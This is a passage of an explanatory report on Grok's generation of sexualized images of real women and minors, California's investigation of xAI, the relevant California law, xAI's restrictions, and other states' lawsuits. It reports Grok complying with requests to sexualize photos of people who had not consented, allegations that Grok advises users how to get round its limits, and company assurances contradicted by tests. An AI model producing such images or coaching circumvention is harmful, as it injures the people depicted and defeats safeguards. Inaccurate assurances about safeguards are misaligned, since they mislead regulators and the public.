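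Fontana and colleagues found a rate of 3 percent, which can't be compared directly with the 65 percent because they collected their data after the January restrictions and used a much stricter definition. Their AI model flagged 2,643 conversations, and a human reviewer rejected 1,117 of them, or 42 percent. The broader counts probably contain fewer errors of that kind, since swimwear is easier to recognize than an explicit request for an intimate image of a real person. Bouchaud's manual check of 100 images, for example, confirmed the AI model's proportions for minimal attire.

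### Bikinis, nudity and CSAM

The figure of three million images is not a count of NCII, because CCDH did not examine the requests or the original photographs. It could not tell whether an image was an edited photo or showed an invented person, whether the original was already sexualized, or whether the person had consented. The figure could include a holiday picture in a swimsuit as well as the pictures CCDH found of people wearing only transparent tape or plastic wrap, which are much closer to nudity. Only 57 of the 1,526 confirmed requests in Fontana and colleagues' data came from users who presented themselves as the person depicted, which suggests that consent was rare, at least among the more explicit requests made a few weeks later.

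Full nudity came mostly from the Grok app and website. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that these could produce far more explicit pictures than @Grok did on X, including nudity and sexual acts. None of the counts includes those private pictures. The well-known totals therefore omit many images that a nudity law would cover, and many of the images they do include might fall outside such a law.

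A picture of a child in a bikini may not be CSAM either, since it need not show sexual conduct. CCDH's researchers also took steps to avoid viewing CSAM, so their figure of 23,000 isn't a count of it. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) describes more extreme material, topless pictures of girls that people on a dark web forum said they had made with Grok. The foundation, a British child protection group, had seen the pictures but relied on those users' claims that Grok had made them.

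Some of the images were cruel in ways that can't be measured by how much clothing people wore. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) described images of women tied up, gagged or covered in blood, and sexual images of children as young as eleven.

### The people in the pictures

Women made up 81 percent of the people shown in minimal attire in Bouchaud's sample. Only 6 percent of all the images showed a public figure whom Gemini could identify, so most of the other people depicted were probably ordinary users or minor influencers. Many of the teenagers were girls who had posted a picture of themselves and asked Grok for something harmless, such as showing them as a ballerina. Men then replied with their own requests.

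Most of the evidence about effects comes from individuals. "I didn't give you my permission," one woman wrote on 5 January under a sexualized picture of herself, Conger and colleagues reported. A woman named Dixon found in December that users had altered photos of her in gym clothes and a bikini. She later welcomed the restrictions but told the news agency AFP that "this should never have happened at all," according to SpaceDaily. A South Carolina woman who is suing xAI says she posted a fully clothed photo on 2 January and found a sexualized version the next day, KQED reported. *Elon Musk's xAI sued again* (2026), published by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, quotes a complaint from another suit, in which lawyers for three teenagers say their clients suffered a "devastating loss of privacy, dignity, and personal safety." No court has yet ruled on whether those claims are true.

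No broad survey exists of the people whom Grok users targeted. Fontana and colleagues cite earlier interviews with 75 people about all kinds of image-based sexual abuse, which found isolation and a feeling of threat that lasted beyond the initial distress. The Canadian regulator also lists blackmail and job loss as risks. It is reasonable to expect similar harm from a convincing fake, since an employer or classmate may not know it is fake. But nobody has measured how often Grok's images caused such harm.

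The number of victims is also unknown. The attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia say there were millions, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). But the studies counted images, and one person can appear in many of them. In a lawsuit described by Michigan Public (2026), a Wyoming woman alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexually explicit images and videos of her from one photograph taken when she was about 11.

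## California's cease-and-desist letter to xAI

Bonta announced his investigation on Wednesday, 14 January 2026, six days after xAI first restricted @Grok. He sent the company a cease-and-desist letter on Friday, 16 January. xAI had until 5 pm on Tuesday, 20 January, to confirm what it was doing about the images, and the Monday in between was a public holiday.

In the letter, Bonta accused xAI of letting users "undress" women and children in ordinary photographs without their knowledge or consent, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The California Attorney General's Office said in its announcement of the letter that xAI had used "spicy mode" as a marketing point and that people were using the pictures to harass public figures and ordinary users. It also said xAI had "reportedly" produced photorealistic images of children engaged in sexual activity.

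The office attributed these claims to news reports and one outside analysis, apparently Bouchaud's, and did not mention any tests of its own. That is normal two days into an investigation, but in court the state would need the pictures and the requests that produced them. The letter therefore also told xAI to preserve evidence. A company that expects a lawsuit generally has to keep relevant records anyway, and a judge can penalize it for destroying them. After 16 January, xAI would have difficulty arguing that it did not expect a lawsuit.

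Bonta demanded that xAI stop creating or publishing digitized sexually explicit material of minors or people who had not consented, and stop helping others to do so. He also demanded that it stop creating or helping to spread any image of a person who was, or appeared to be, under 18 and engaging in or simulating sexual conduct.

These demands did not cover everything Bonta complained about. The only statistic in his announcement was that more than half of 20,000 Grok images showed people in minimal clothing. But "digitized sexually explicit material" legally requires nudity or sexual conduct, so xAI could have met all three demands and still let users edit photos of strangers to show them in bikinis. Bonta also asked for more than the law he cited clearly requires. He told xAI to stop creating the material at all, while the main civil statute applies to someone who both creates and discloses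 it.

### The deepfake law and its 2025 amendment

That statute, Civil Code section 1708.86, fits the Grok images better than any other law in the letter. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025) contains its current text. A person or company is liable for creating and intentionally disclosing a realistic fake that shows a real person nude or in sexual conduct. The state must also prove that the maker knew, or reasonably should have known, that the person shown had not consented or was a minor. Consent requires a signed, plain-language agreement that describes the material. xAI would struggle to argue that it assumed people had agreed, because it told the Canadian regulator that it had no process for obtaining consent.

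The harder question is whether xAI or the user created and disclosed a picture. The user chose the photograph and typed the request, but xAI's model drew the body and xAI's @Grok account posted the result. xAI could argue that it disclosed nothing "intentionally" because no employee decided to publish any particular picture. The state could answer that xAI designed the account to publish what the model generated. The statute's wording allows both readings.

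To "disclose" means to publish something, make it available or distribute it to the public, but the Grok app and website gave pictures only to the user who asked for them. One plaintiff in a federal lawsuit in San José alleges that her father used Grok to turn images of her as a minor into sexual ones. The images did not appear on X, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). The app and website produced most of the full nudity, but only @Grok published images, so many of Grok's images met only one half of the test.

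AB 621, which amended section 1708.86, made the state's position much stronger. Governor Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, the day after Musk posted the picture of himself in a bikini. Most of the surge in images came after it took effect. For pictures from late December, the state would have to rely on the 2019 version, which covered "an audiovisual work" and left some doubt about still pictures, whereas the amended version expressly includes "an image".

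AB 621 also extended liability to anyone who "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" the creation and disclosure of this material. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, who sponsored the bill, told legislators that the old law did not apply to businesses that helped such websites operate, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 621 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Under the new provision, the state could treat the user as having created and published the picture and xAI as having helped. It would have to prove that a user broke the law, that xAI's service helped, and that xAI knew of the risk and disregarded it. The best evidence of recklessness may be that xAI took 11 days to add new limits after learning of the problem.

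The amendment treats a "deepfake pornography service" more harshly. A court must presume that its operator knew the people depicted had not consented, unless the operator can produce their written consent. But the term covers only a service whose "primary purpose" is to make such material, and Grok is a general chatbot. The state could argue that spicy mode was a separate service with that purpose, but this argument seems weak because the mode could also depict invented adults.

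A company that supplies such a service must cut it off within 30 days of receiving sufficient evidence from a victim or prosecutor. If it doesn't, a court must presume that it is breaking the law. This could matter to xAI if other companies build nudification apps on its technology. Three Tennessee teenagers who sued xAI in March 2026 allege that this happened, according to *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026).

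People depicted in the images can sue for damages. AB 621 also gave the attorney general and local prosecutors an express right to sue, and they need not prove actual harm. The penalty is $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 if the defendant acted with malice. Malice includes knowing that harm is probable and deliberately failing to avoid it. The letter could help the state prove malice for any unlawful image that Grok produced after 16 January, because Bonta had by then told xAI about the harm in writing.

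### The criminal laws

Penal Code sections 311 and following cover obscene material and CSAM. They make it a crime to knowingly produce, distribute or possess images of a minor engaging in or simulating sexual conduct. Since 2025, they have also covered AI-generated material. Local district attorneys bring most of these cases, but the attorney general can also prosecute. The maximum penalty for commercial distribution is six years in prison and a $100,000 fine.

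In a case against xAI, the difficult part would be proving that the company acted "knowingly". A user who asked for a sexual picture of a child knew what he wanted, but the state would have to show that someone responsible at xAI knew what the images were or meant to help users make them. Musk said in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). If true, that helps Musk personally, but it does not settle what xAI's safety staff knew, and an image can be CSAM without full nudity.

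Penal Code section 647(j)(4) began as a law against "revenge porn", the sharing of private sexual pictures without consent. Since 2025 it has also covered realistic fakes. It is a crime to intentionally create and distribute a fake picture of an identifiable person's intimate body parts, or of that person in a sexual act, if a reasonable viewer would think the picture was genuine. The distributor must have known, or had reason to know, that it would cause serious emotional distress, and the victim must suffer that distress. A first offense is a misdemeanor, with up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine.

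This law also fits the user better than the company, because it expressly covers someone who asks another person to distribute the picture. When @Grok replied publicly, the user's request was usually visible in the same thread, so xAI could argue that nobody would have mistaken the picture for a genuine photograph. Prosecutors could reply that the test is how real the picture itself looks, and that a copy can spread without the thread. Section 1708.86 avoids part of this argument, because a disclaimer in the material is not a defense under it.

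### Three images and the Unfair Competition Law

The fourth law in the letter, the UCL, lets the state bring a civil case based on violations of the other three. Chiu used it this way in August 2024, when he sued some of the largest websites that make sexual deepfakes. The attorney general, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers can seek UCL penalties, but they must prove that the business itself took part in the unlawful practice, not just that a user committed a crime. xAI's part was to design the tool, choose its safeguards, promote its adult mode and run the account that published the pictures.

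The four laws give different results for three kinds of image that Grok users requested.

| Law | Clothed adult altered to appear nude | Clothed adult altered into a bikini | Person who appears to be under 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Code 1708.86 | Covered if someone discloses it to the public | Not covered, unless it shows sexual conduct | Covered if it shows a real minor nude or in sexual conduct and someone discloses it |
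| Penal Code 311 and following | Not as CSAM | Not covered | Covered if it shows real or simulated sexual conduct |
| Penal Code 647(j)(4) | Covered if realistic, distributed and seriously distressing | Usually not covered | Same test as for an adult; must be an identifiable person |
| UCL | Covered through the laws above | Only as an "unfair" or "fraudulent" practice | Covered through the laws above; otherwise as for a bikini |

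A picture of a nude adult is the clearest case. If @Grok posts one in a thread, the state can show nudity and disclosure, and it can argue about xAI's role. If a user makes the same picture in the app and keeps it private, section 1708.86 probably does not apply.

Section 1708.86 may not cover pictures that show people in bikinis. The lead plaintiff in the San José case is a South Carolina woman whose clothed photo Grok altered in early January. The altered version showed her in a revealing bikini, according to Hendrix (2026). The section defines "nude" as visible genitals, pubic area or anus, or a female's postpubescent nipple or areola, all of which an ordinary bikini covers. A very small or transparent one might not. Section 647(j)(4) goes slightly further because it can apply to images showing part of a breast or body parts clearly visible through clothing. Some clothed pictures could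 also qualify as sexual conduct, which in section 1708.86 includes "sadomasochistic abuse". That could matter for the images of women tied up and gagged.

The state would have to use the other two parts of the UCL for the remaining bikini pictures. It could argue that letting strangers sexualize people's photos in public was unfair, or that promising users protection that did not exist was fraudulent. Either claim would be less certain to succeed than one under a statute that bans the pictures themselves. Many of the three million images in the best-known estimate may be bikini pictures of this kind.

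How the law treats the third image depends on details that the word "underage" leaves out. If the image shows sexual conduct, the criminal law can apply even if the child is invented, although the First Amendment limits this. In 2002, the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on computer-generated child pornography that involved no real children. Section 1708.86 applies only to images of real people. It is also oddly weak for the youngest children, because a topless picture of a girl who has not reached puberty does not meet its definition of "nude". A picture of a child in an ordinary swimsuit probably falls outside both laws, but a sexual pose could bring it under the criminal law, which covers displaying the genital area to arouse the viewer.

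### An illustrative penalty

The numbers below are an illustration, not an estimate of what xAI owes. Start with the 1.8 million sexualized images of women that Conger and colleagues estimated. Suppose that 1 percent showed nudity or sexual conduct and that one in ten of those had a strong enough connection to California. That leaves 1,800 images. If a court counted each as a violation, the maximum under the UCL would be:

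1,800 × $2,500 = $4.5 million

That is very little for a company the size of SpaceX. Chiu had complained that the penalties available to prosecutors under their general powers were "relatively small". Under section 1708.86, the same 1,800 images would cost xAI $45 million, or $90 million with malice, and the state can seek these penalties in addition to those under the UCL. AB 621 therefore allows larger penalties per image than the UCL, but only for images that meet its definition. The state could also include bikini pictures in a UCL claim if it proved that they were an unfair practice. This is the most uncertain legal theory, but it could produce the largest penalty, because adding 100,000 of these pictures would raise the maximum by $250 million.

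### Is xAI the creator of the images?

xAI's most important defense would probably be Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. If it applied to Grok's images, it could defeat most of the state's case. Section 1708.86 has an express exception for conduct that Section 230 protects, and although Section 230 leaves federal criminal law alone, it makes no similar exception for state crimes.

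The protection covers information from "another" content provider. The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. When a user uploads a fake nude to X, the user is the content provider and X hosts the image. With @Grok, the user provides a clothed photo and a line of text, and xAI's model produces the naked body.

xAI could argue that Grok is a neutral tool, like a photo editor, and that the user makes the picture unlawful by asking for it. Federal courts in California have protected services that only pass on or arrange what users supply, but not those that contribute materially to what makes the content illegal. On that test the state has the better argument. A fake nude is illegal because of the nudity, and the nudity comes from the model. The argument is weaker if a user uploads a picture that is already explicit and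 asks for a small change.

Recent rulings help only indirectly. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) describes a case in which a court held that Section 230 barred a claim against X over ordinary hosting of pornography that a user had posted. In February 2026 a California judge tentatively refused to dismiss the state's claims that TikTok designed its app to be addictive to children, according to Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026). That ruling supports Bonta's office in treating a product's design as the company's own conduct, but it was tentative and did not involve generated images.

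The private lawsuits over Grok may produce a more direct answer. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) identifies the Tennessee teenagers' case as a possible test of Section 230. The rulings reported so far have mostly been about procedure. A judge refused xAI's request to pause the San José case and move it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). In a New York case, a judge refused to delay a transfer to Texas (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images*, 2026).

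### Free speech

xAI has already used the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, to challenge a Minnesota law against nudification tools. It argued that the law was so broad that it could cover shirtless men, harmless swimwear and satire. Its example was an AI-generated picture of the politicians J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). The company also objected that the definition of "intimate part" included body parts that people routinely show in public, Fortune (2026) reported. Some of this criticism came from people with no stake in xAI's business. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), disliked both Musk and nudification apps but thought the law was not narrowly tailored.

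Minnesota replied that a company asking a court to strike down a whole law before anyone has enforced it must show that the law's unconstitutional uses outweigh its legitimate ones. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office argued in its brief that xAI had come nowhere near showing this and had effectively conceded that the law had many valid uses.

On 4 September 2026 Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI nudification while the case continued. xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images, he wrote, as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). But he based his decision on xAI's failure to show urgent harm and did not decide the First Amendment question, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). About four weeks later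 a federal appeals court temporarily blocked the law, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). That order does not bind courts in California, which is in a different federal circuit, but it does show that judges may take xAI's challenge seriously.

Section 1708.86 should be easier to defend than the Minnesota law. It applies only to material that is disclosed, defines nudity narrowly, and exempts political or newsworthy works and protected commentary. The sumo picture would probably be legal under it. Because the narrow definition excludes bikini pictures, it also protects the law from the claim that it bans ordinary swimwear. If Bonta's office instead used the UCL against bikini pictures, it would lose part of that advantage and invite the argument xAI made in Minnesota.

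In an earlier deepfake case, a court blocked much of California's law on deceptive election material. That law restricted political speech, which courts protect most strongly, and a guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) thought a law on intimate images would be easier to defend for that reason. California Civil Liberties Advocacy opposed AB 621 when it was still a bill, citing free speech and platform liability, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

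### Blaming the user

In its November statement, xAI blamed "bad actors" for misusing Grok and said they should face prosecution, Rankin reported. By the company's count for 2026, it suspended 52,222 accounts over child-exploitation images and sent 73,604 reports about users to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and at least 244 arrests followed, according to TechSpot.

These figures would help xAI show that it did not want the images and acted against users who requested them. They are less useful for judging whether its safeguards were adequate at the end of December, because a large number of reports can reflect careful monitoring, heavy misuse, or both.

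Under AB 621, a user who breaks the law and a company that recklessly helps are both liable. Another 2025 statute, AB 316, bars companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. xAI could still argue that a particular user defeated a reasonable safeguard. That argument is stronger if the user spent an hour disguising a request than if the user typed "put her in a bikini" under a stranger's photo and got the picture on the first try.

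### Past conduct and the state of the investigation

If xAI has fully fixed Grok, it has a good argument against an injunction, since a judge may see no need to forbid conduct that has ended and is unlikely to resume. It could still face penalties for earlier images. Bonta made this point when he told Reuters that stopping does not earn a company "a pass". A quick fix can reduce the penalties, though, because a judge setting a UCL penalty considers how long the misconduct lasted and whether it was willful.

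Bonta also has time to sue. The state has three years under section 1708.86, counted from when someone discovered or should have discovered the images, and generally four years under the UCL. For the pictures @Grok posted in early January 2026, those deadlines probably fall in early January 2029 and early January 2030, before his second full term ends in January 2031.

In April, Reuters listed California's investigation among those still open, in a story about SpaceX warning potential investors that it could lose access to markets because of such inquiries. On 23 November, the day Oregon and Virginia sued, Barmann wrote that there had been no update from Bonta's office since January. He overlooked the February interview, but nothing substantial had become public after it. By early December the office had still not announced a lawsuit, a settlement or an end to the investigation.

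The investigation may still be active despite the silence. Bonta's office can issue subpoenas and negotiate without announcing either, and it may prefer to wait until a judge in one of the private cases decides whether Section 230 covers Grok's images. Or the office may have done little since the winter.

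## xAI's response and image generation for paying users

By the time Bonta gave his interview in February, xAI had restricted Grok several times. The changes are hard to follow because a limit on the public @Grok account often did not apply to the website, the app or the chatbot inside X.

### The January restrictions

xAI first described the images of children as an "isolated" lapse and said it was urgently fixing its safeguards, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). Grok's pictures of minors in minimal clothing appeared to break xAI's own acceptable use policy, as Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) pointed out on 2 January. A few days later Musk warned users that anyone making illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

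xAI's lawyers later said that its earliest change, made on or around 4 January, was to strengthen its filters against sexualized images of minors, according to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) in a case brought by Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online abuse. That is four days before the first new measures in the Canadian regulator's account. If the lawyers are right, xAI acted on the worst images about a week after it learned of the problem, but the stronger filters did not protect adults.

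On 8 January xAI limited @Grok's image tools to paying subscribers, without restricting what images they could request. The tools had been free on X, with daily limits, and they remained free in the standalone app, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). The website also stayed open to non-subscribers, as Holyrood's *X limits Grok AI image generation feature to paid users* reported. On X, free users could still reach the image generator by opening the Grok tab instead of tagging @Grok, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's X Says It Will (Sort of) Crack Down*.

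On 14 January, the day Bonta announced his investigation, X said it had stopped @Grok from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The restriction applied to all users, including subscribers. In a statement quoted by DW, X also said it now blocked all users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". This location-based block covered @Grok and the chatbot inside X. Campaign Asia's *X removes Grok undressing feature following backlash* reported that the block would also extend to the Grok app in countries that banned such edits, including the United Kingdom if a planned law passed.

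A block that depends on local law may do little in California. The state's deepfake law probably does not cover an ordinary bikini picture, so xAI could have decided that such images were legal there. The company did not publish a list of the places where it considered them illegal. Users can also get around this kind of block by connecting through a server elsewhere.

xAI's lawyers described a broader change in a letter to Offlimits in March. By 20 January at the latest, they wrote, the company had restricted images of real people in revealing clothing worldwide. The restriction applied to @Grok, the chatbot inside X and the website. If it worked, Californians would have had the same protection as anyone else, whatever their state's law said. But the Dutch judge noted that the standalone app was apparently missing from the list, and could not see why.

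### Tests after the restrictions

Journalists began testing the new limits almost immediately. Reuters ran the largest test and reported it in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine reporters uploaded fully clothed photos of themselves and one another, told Grok that the people shown had not consented, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the full results.

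LBC reported that The Guardian tested Grok Imagine outside X. *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*, from Engadget, reports that a journalist at The Verge used photos of himself. Euronews also made a request, reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026). Offlimits submitted its examples to the Amsterdam court.

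| Tester | Date in 2026 | Product | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 14–16 January | Grok chatbot | 55 | 45 sexualized images (82%) |
| Gizmodo | 15 January | Website | Not reported | Made a picture of Musk in a bikini and was willing to remove the bikini |
| The Guardian | Published 16 January | Standalone Grok Imagine | Not reported | Turned photos of clothed women into videos of them stripping to bikinis |
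| Euronews | 20 January | Grok; version not specified | 1 reported | Refused |
| Reuters | 27–28 January | Grok chatbot | 43 | 29 sexualized images (67%) |
| The Verge | After 14 January | App, website and chatbot inside X | Not reported | Undressed the male reporter on all three, for free |
| Offlimits | 9 March | Grok; free and paid accounts | Not reported | Made a video undressing a real man, among other examples |

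The restrictions on @Grok had some effect. Reuters reporters found that the public account no longer produced "the same flood" of sexualized pictures. It still produced some, as Fontana and colleagues confirmed cases from February and March.

The chatbot did much worse. In 31 of the first 45 successful attempts, the reporters had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. The success rate was lower in the second round, but that may be due to chance. With so few attempts, a difference that large would appear about one time in ten even if nothing had changed.

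The second round matters more because it took place a week after the worldwide restriction that xAI's lawyers described. Either that restriction often failed or the reporters were using the app, which it may not have covered; Reuters refers only to the "chatbot". The reporters also sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, which all declined every time. Refusing such requests was therefore technically possible, at least when the user openly said that the subject had not agreed.

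The Reuters tests are evidence that xAI's safeguards did not do what people would have expected from its announcements, which could help the state argue under the UCL that the company misled the public. They do not prove that xAI broke California's deepfake law, because the reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts and Grok did not produce them.

IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that WIRED found in June that Grok Imagine was still hosting such deepfakes. A Ukrainian summary, InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), says there were dozens of images and videos. Some were stylized and others looked like real photographs. Some of the material became unavailable after WIRED asked about it. The investigation is good evidence that xAI was slow to find and remove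 such images, but it does not measure how often Grok agreed to make new ones.

### Bonta's two complaints

Bonta told Reuters in February that xAI had deflected responsibility. Reuters did not report which statements he meant, but Musk's warning in January fits the description because it dealt only with what users did. The company's repeated answer to detailed questions from Reuters, "Legacy Media Lies", also fits.

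xAI continued to hold users responsible after the interview. Its lawyers argued in Amsterdam that the user generates the image and "uses Grok as a tool". In July xAI sued a South Carolina man, alleging that he had used several accounts and misleading prompts to make explicit deepfakes of adults and minors (Maruf, 2026, *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*). Police had arrested him earlier in the year.

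People who make these pictures deserve blame, and it is reasonable for xAI to sue one of them. But xAI decides what its software will produce. The Dutch judge reasoned that this control made the company the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it was also liable for them. That seems better than choosing between the user and the company.

Bonta also complained that xAI still let paying subscribers generate some sexualized content. This could refer to sexual images of invented adults or to nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) of real people. Sexual images of invented adults are generally legal in the United States unless they are obscene, and a company may charge for them. The law treats NCII differently. Generating an image from a description of an imaginary woman is therefore effectively a different use from generating one from a colleague's photo, even if subscribers do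 both with the same tool.

xAI had sold the first kind of content since the summer of 2025. It launched spicy mode for people who paid for its SuperGrok or Premium+ plans, according to MediaPost's *xAI Invites Grok Users To Create Not-Safe-For-Work Videos In Seconds*. If Bonta was referring to invented adults, he was describing a product that he might dislike but would struggle to ban. If he meant pictures of real people, he was accusing xAI of continuing the conduct he had ordered it to stop, and of breaking its own promise that the new limits applied to subscribers.

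The same confusion affects some of the research. AI Forensics analyzed 2,000 Grok conversations on 19 January and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity, Desmarais reported. That share does not by itself show how many of the pictures were of real people, since a service that offers adult content will have many users who ask for it.

xAI could allow sexual pictures generated from a written description and refuse to sexualize any uploaded photo of a person. It would also have to catch requests that identify a real person by name or close description. These limits would block some harmless uses, such as adults editing their own photos, unless xAI checked identity and consent. The age of an invented person can also be hard to determine. Offlimits gave the court a sexualized image of a fictional girl it estimated to be about 14, and the judge could not establish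 with certainty that she was a minor.

The tests also suggest that, by the time Bonta spoke, people could make these images without paying. The Verge got its pictures for free, without an account on the website, and Offlimits later succeeded with both free and paid accounts. Bonta's complaint may have been right about subscribers but understated the problem.

### Does a paywall protect anyone?

X argued that limiting @Grok's image tools to subscribers would help it hold people who abused the account responsible. X has subscribers' names and payment details, so it can potentially identify those who misuse the tool (Eunews, 2026). The price also deters casual users, who may have joined the bikini trend only because it was free and easy. On 9 January, the day after the change, there was "a noticeable decline" in explicit deepfakes from Grok, according to an Associated Press story carried by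 LexisNexis (2026). The story gives no count, and other measures may have contributed.

Critics thought charging for the feature made things worse. A spokesperson for the British prime minister's office said the change turned the creation of unlawful images "into a premium service", SpaceDaily reported. The lawsuit Virginia's attorney general filed in November said the paywall "simply made that generation profitable", as quoted by Rankin. Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert, told Fortune (2026) that a month's subscription was "not a robust solution".

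A subscription cost only $8 a month and came with higher usage limits, according to the Star Tribune's *Musk's Grok chatbot restricts image generation after global backlash to sexualized deepfakes*. A subscriber could therefore make more pictures than a free user. xAI also had a financial interest in adult content. Downloads of the app and spending inside it jumped after the company added sexual features, according to Storyboard18's *Grok NSFW backlash reignites debate over how far AI chatbots should go*. xAI has not published how many people subscribed to keep using @Grok's image tools, so nobody outside the company can say how much it earned from the paywall.

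Traceable accounts help only after someone has made a picture, and they help most when it is clearly illegal and the police can act on it. They do much less about a bikini edit that breaks no law, because nobody can be charged. According to Silverman, Oregon's lawsuit alleges that xAI had submitted more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation since 2025, and that fewer than 13,500 were initially usable because the rest lacked details investigators needed. Those reports were not limited to paying users, so they don't directly show how well the paywall works.

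A paywall can support a filter, but it provides no way to check whether the woman in a photo has agreed to an edit. X seems to have recognized this within a week, when it extended the ban on bikini edits to subscribers. The free app and website weakened the paywall further, since anyone who didn't want to pay or give a name could use them instead.

### The company's defense

xAI has never defended NCII or CSAM. It told the Amsterdam court that it shared Offlimits' aim of stopping both, and it asked the foundation for the accounts, dates and prompts behind its tests so that it could investigate. When xAI's lawyers received the examples, they repeated the prompts in the chatbot inside X and reported that it refused. This is a fair point in the company's favor, though a weak one, because a few refusals prove little. Offlimits' examples have the opposite limitation: they prove that Grok sometimes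 failed, but not how often.

The lawyers also argued that no company could give a "100% guarantee", because malicious users keep finding ways around safeguards, according to IO+'s *Dutch court bans Grok AI from making non consensual nudes*. That is true of any filter, but the judge pointed out that it contradicted their letter of 6 March, in which they "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok still permitted NCII of identifiable people. The judge also noted that xAI had not tested prompts that specified a child's age, because the law forbids it. That was a good reason not to run the test, but without it xAI had less basis for saying that such images were impossible.

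xAI issued a statement on 23 November, after Oregon and Virginia sued. The company blamed users who broke its terms and worked around its safeguards, and said it had "acted promptly to tighten its protections" and was continuing to test and adjust them. It also said its software screens every prompt before Grok makes an image and checks every result.

According to its lawyers, xAI strengthened the filters for children about a week after it learned of the problem, but took up to 23 days to restrict revealing images of real people worldwide. The worldwide restriction was slow for a service that was posting hundreds of thousands of pictures a day, especially since a company can switch off a feature while it works on a better filter.

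xAI's parent was preparing for the legal cost by spring. In May SpaceX told potential investors that it had set aside $530 million for legal complaints, including some about Grok, according to InternetUA. The sum was not an estimate of what it might owe California.

### What Grok permits now

As of early December 2026, xAI says its protections are designed to block any request for explicit images of minors or real people. The November statement does not prohibit explicit images of invented adults. Musk has said that Grok may allow the kind of nudity found in R-rated films, so the company's rules probably still allow adult content about fictional people.

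xAI's current rule on bikini pictures is less clear. In January X promised to stop edits that put real people in "revealing clothing", but the November statement refers only to "explicit" images. xAI may still apply the broader rule, though the November statement does not commit it to doing so.

Several states say that Grok does not follow even the narrower rule. Oregon and Virginia allege that it can still produce NCII and "even advises users how to circumvent" its limits, The Record reported. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reports that the state, which sued on 1 December, alleges that @Grok still answers requests under other people's photos with realistic nude pictures, including of children. No court has ruled on these claims, and no journalist or researcher has published a test from this autumn that gives the number of attempts and the success rate. The latest such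 figures for the chatbot are from January and are too old to give Bonta the confirmation he asked for.

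## What other states and countries did about the same images

Oregon and Virginia sued Elon Musk's companies over Grok on 23 November 2026, ten months after Bonta sent xAI his letter. They were the first states to sue SpaceX over the images, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026). New Mexico sued Musk himself on 1 December. The attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia, Dan Rayfield and Jay Jones, both Democrats, worked together but filed separately, each under his own state's consumer protection law. They mainly accuse the companies of misleading the public about how safe Grok and X were, whereas Bonta's letter began with the images and the people in them.

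Other attorneys general had already written to xAI in January. In *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*, Brian Schwalb of Washington, D.C., accused xAI of having "purposely designed" Grok to be able to produce explicit material before building it into X. The November lawsuits develop that accusation and add one about false assurances.

### What Oregon and Virginia allege

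Rayfield filed his case in Multnomah County Circuit Court in Portland. He named SpaceX, X Corp. and two xAI companies, Silverman reported. Jones sued SpaceX, X and the AI subsidiary in a state court in Richmond. Because both suits name SpaceX, the parent company, the states could try to collect from it as well as from the subsidiary that built Grok.

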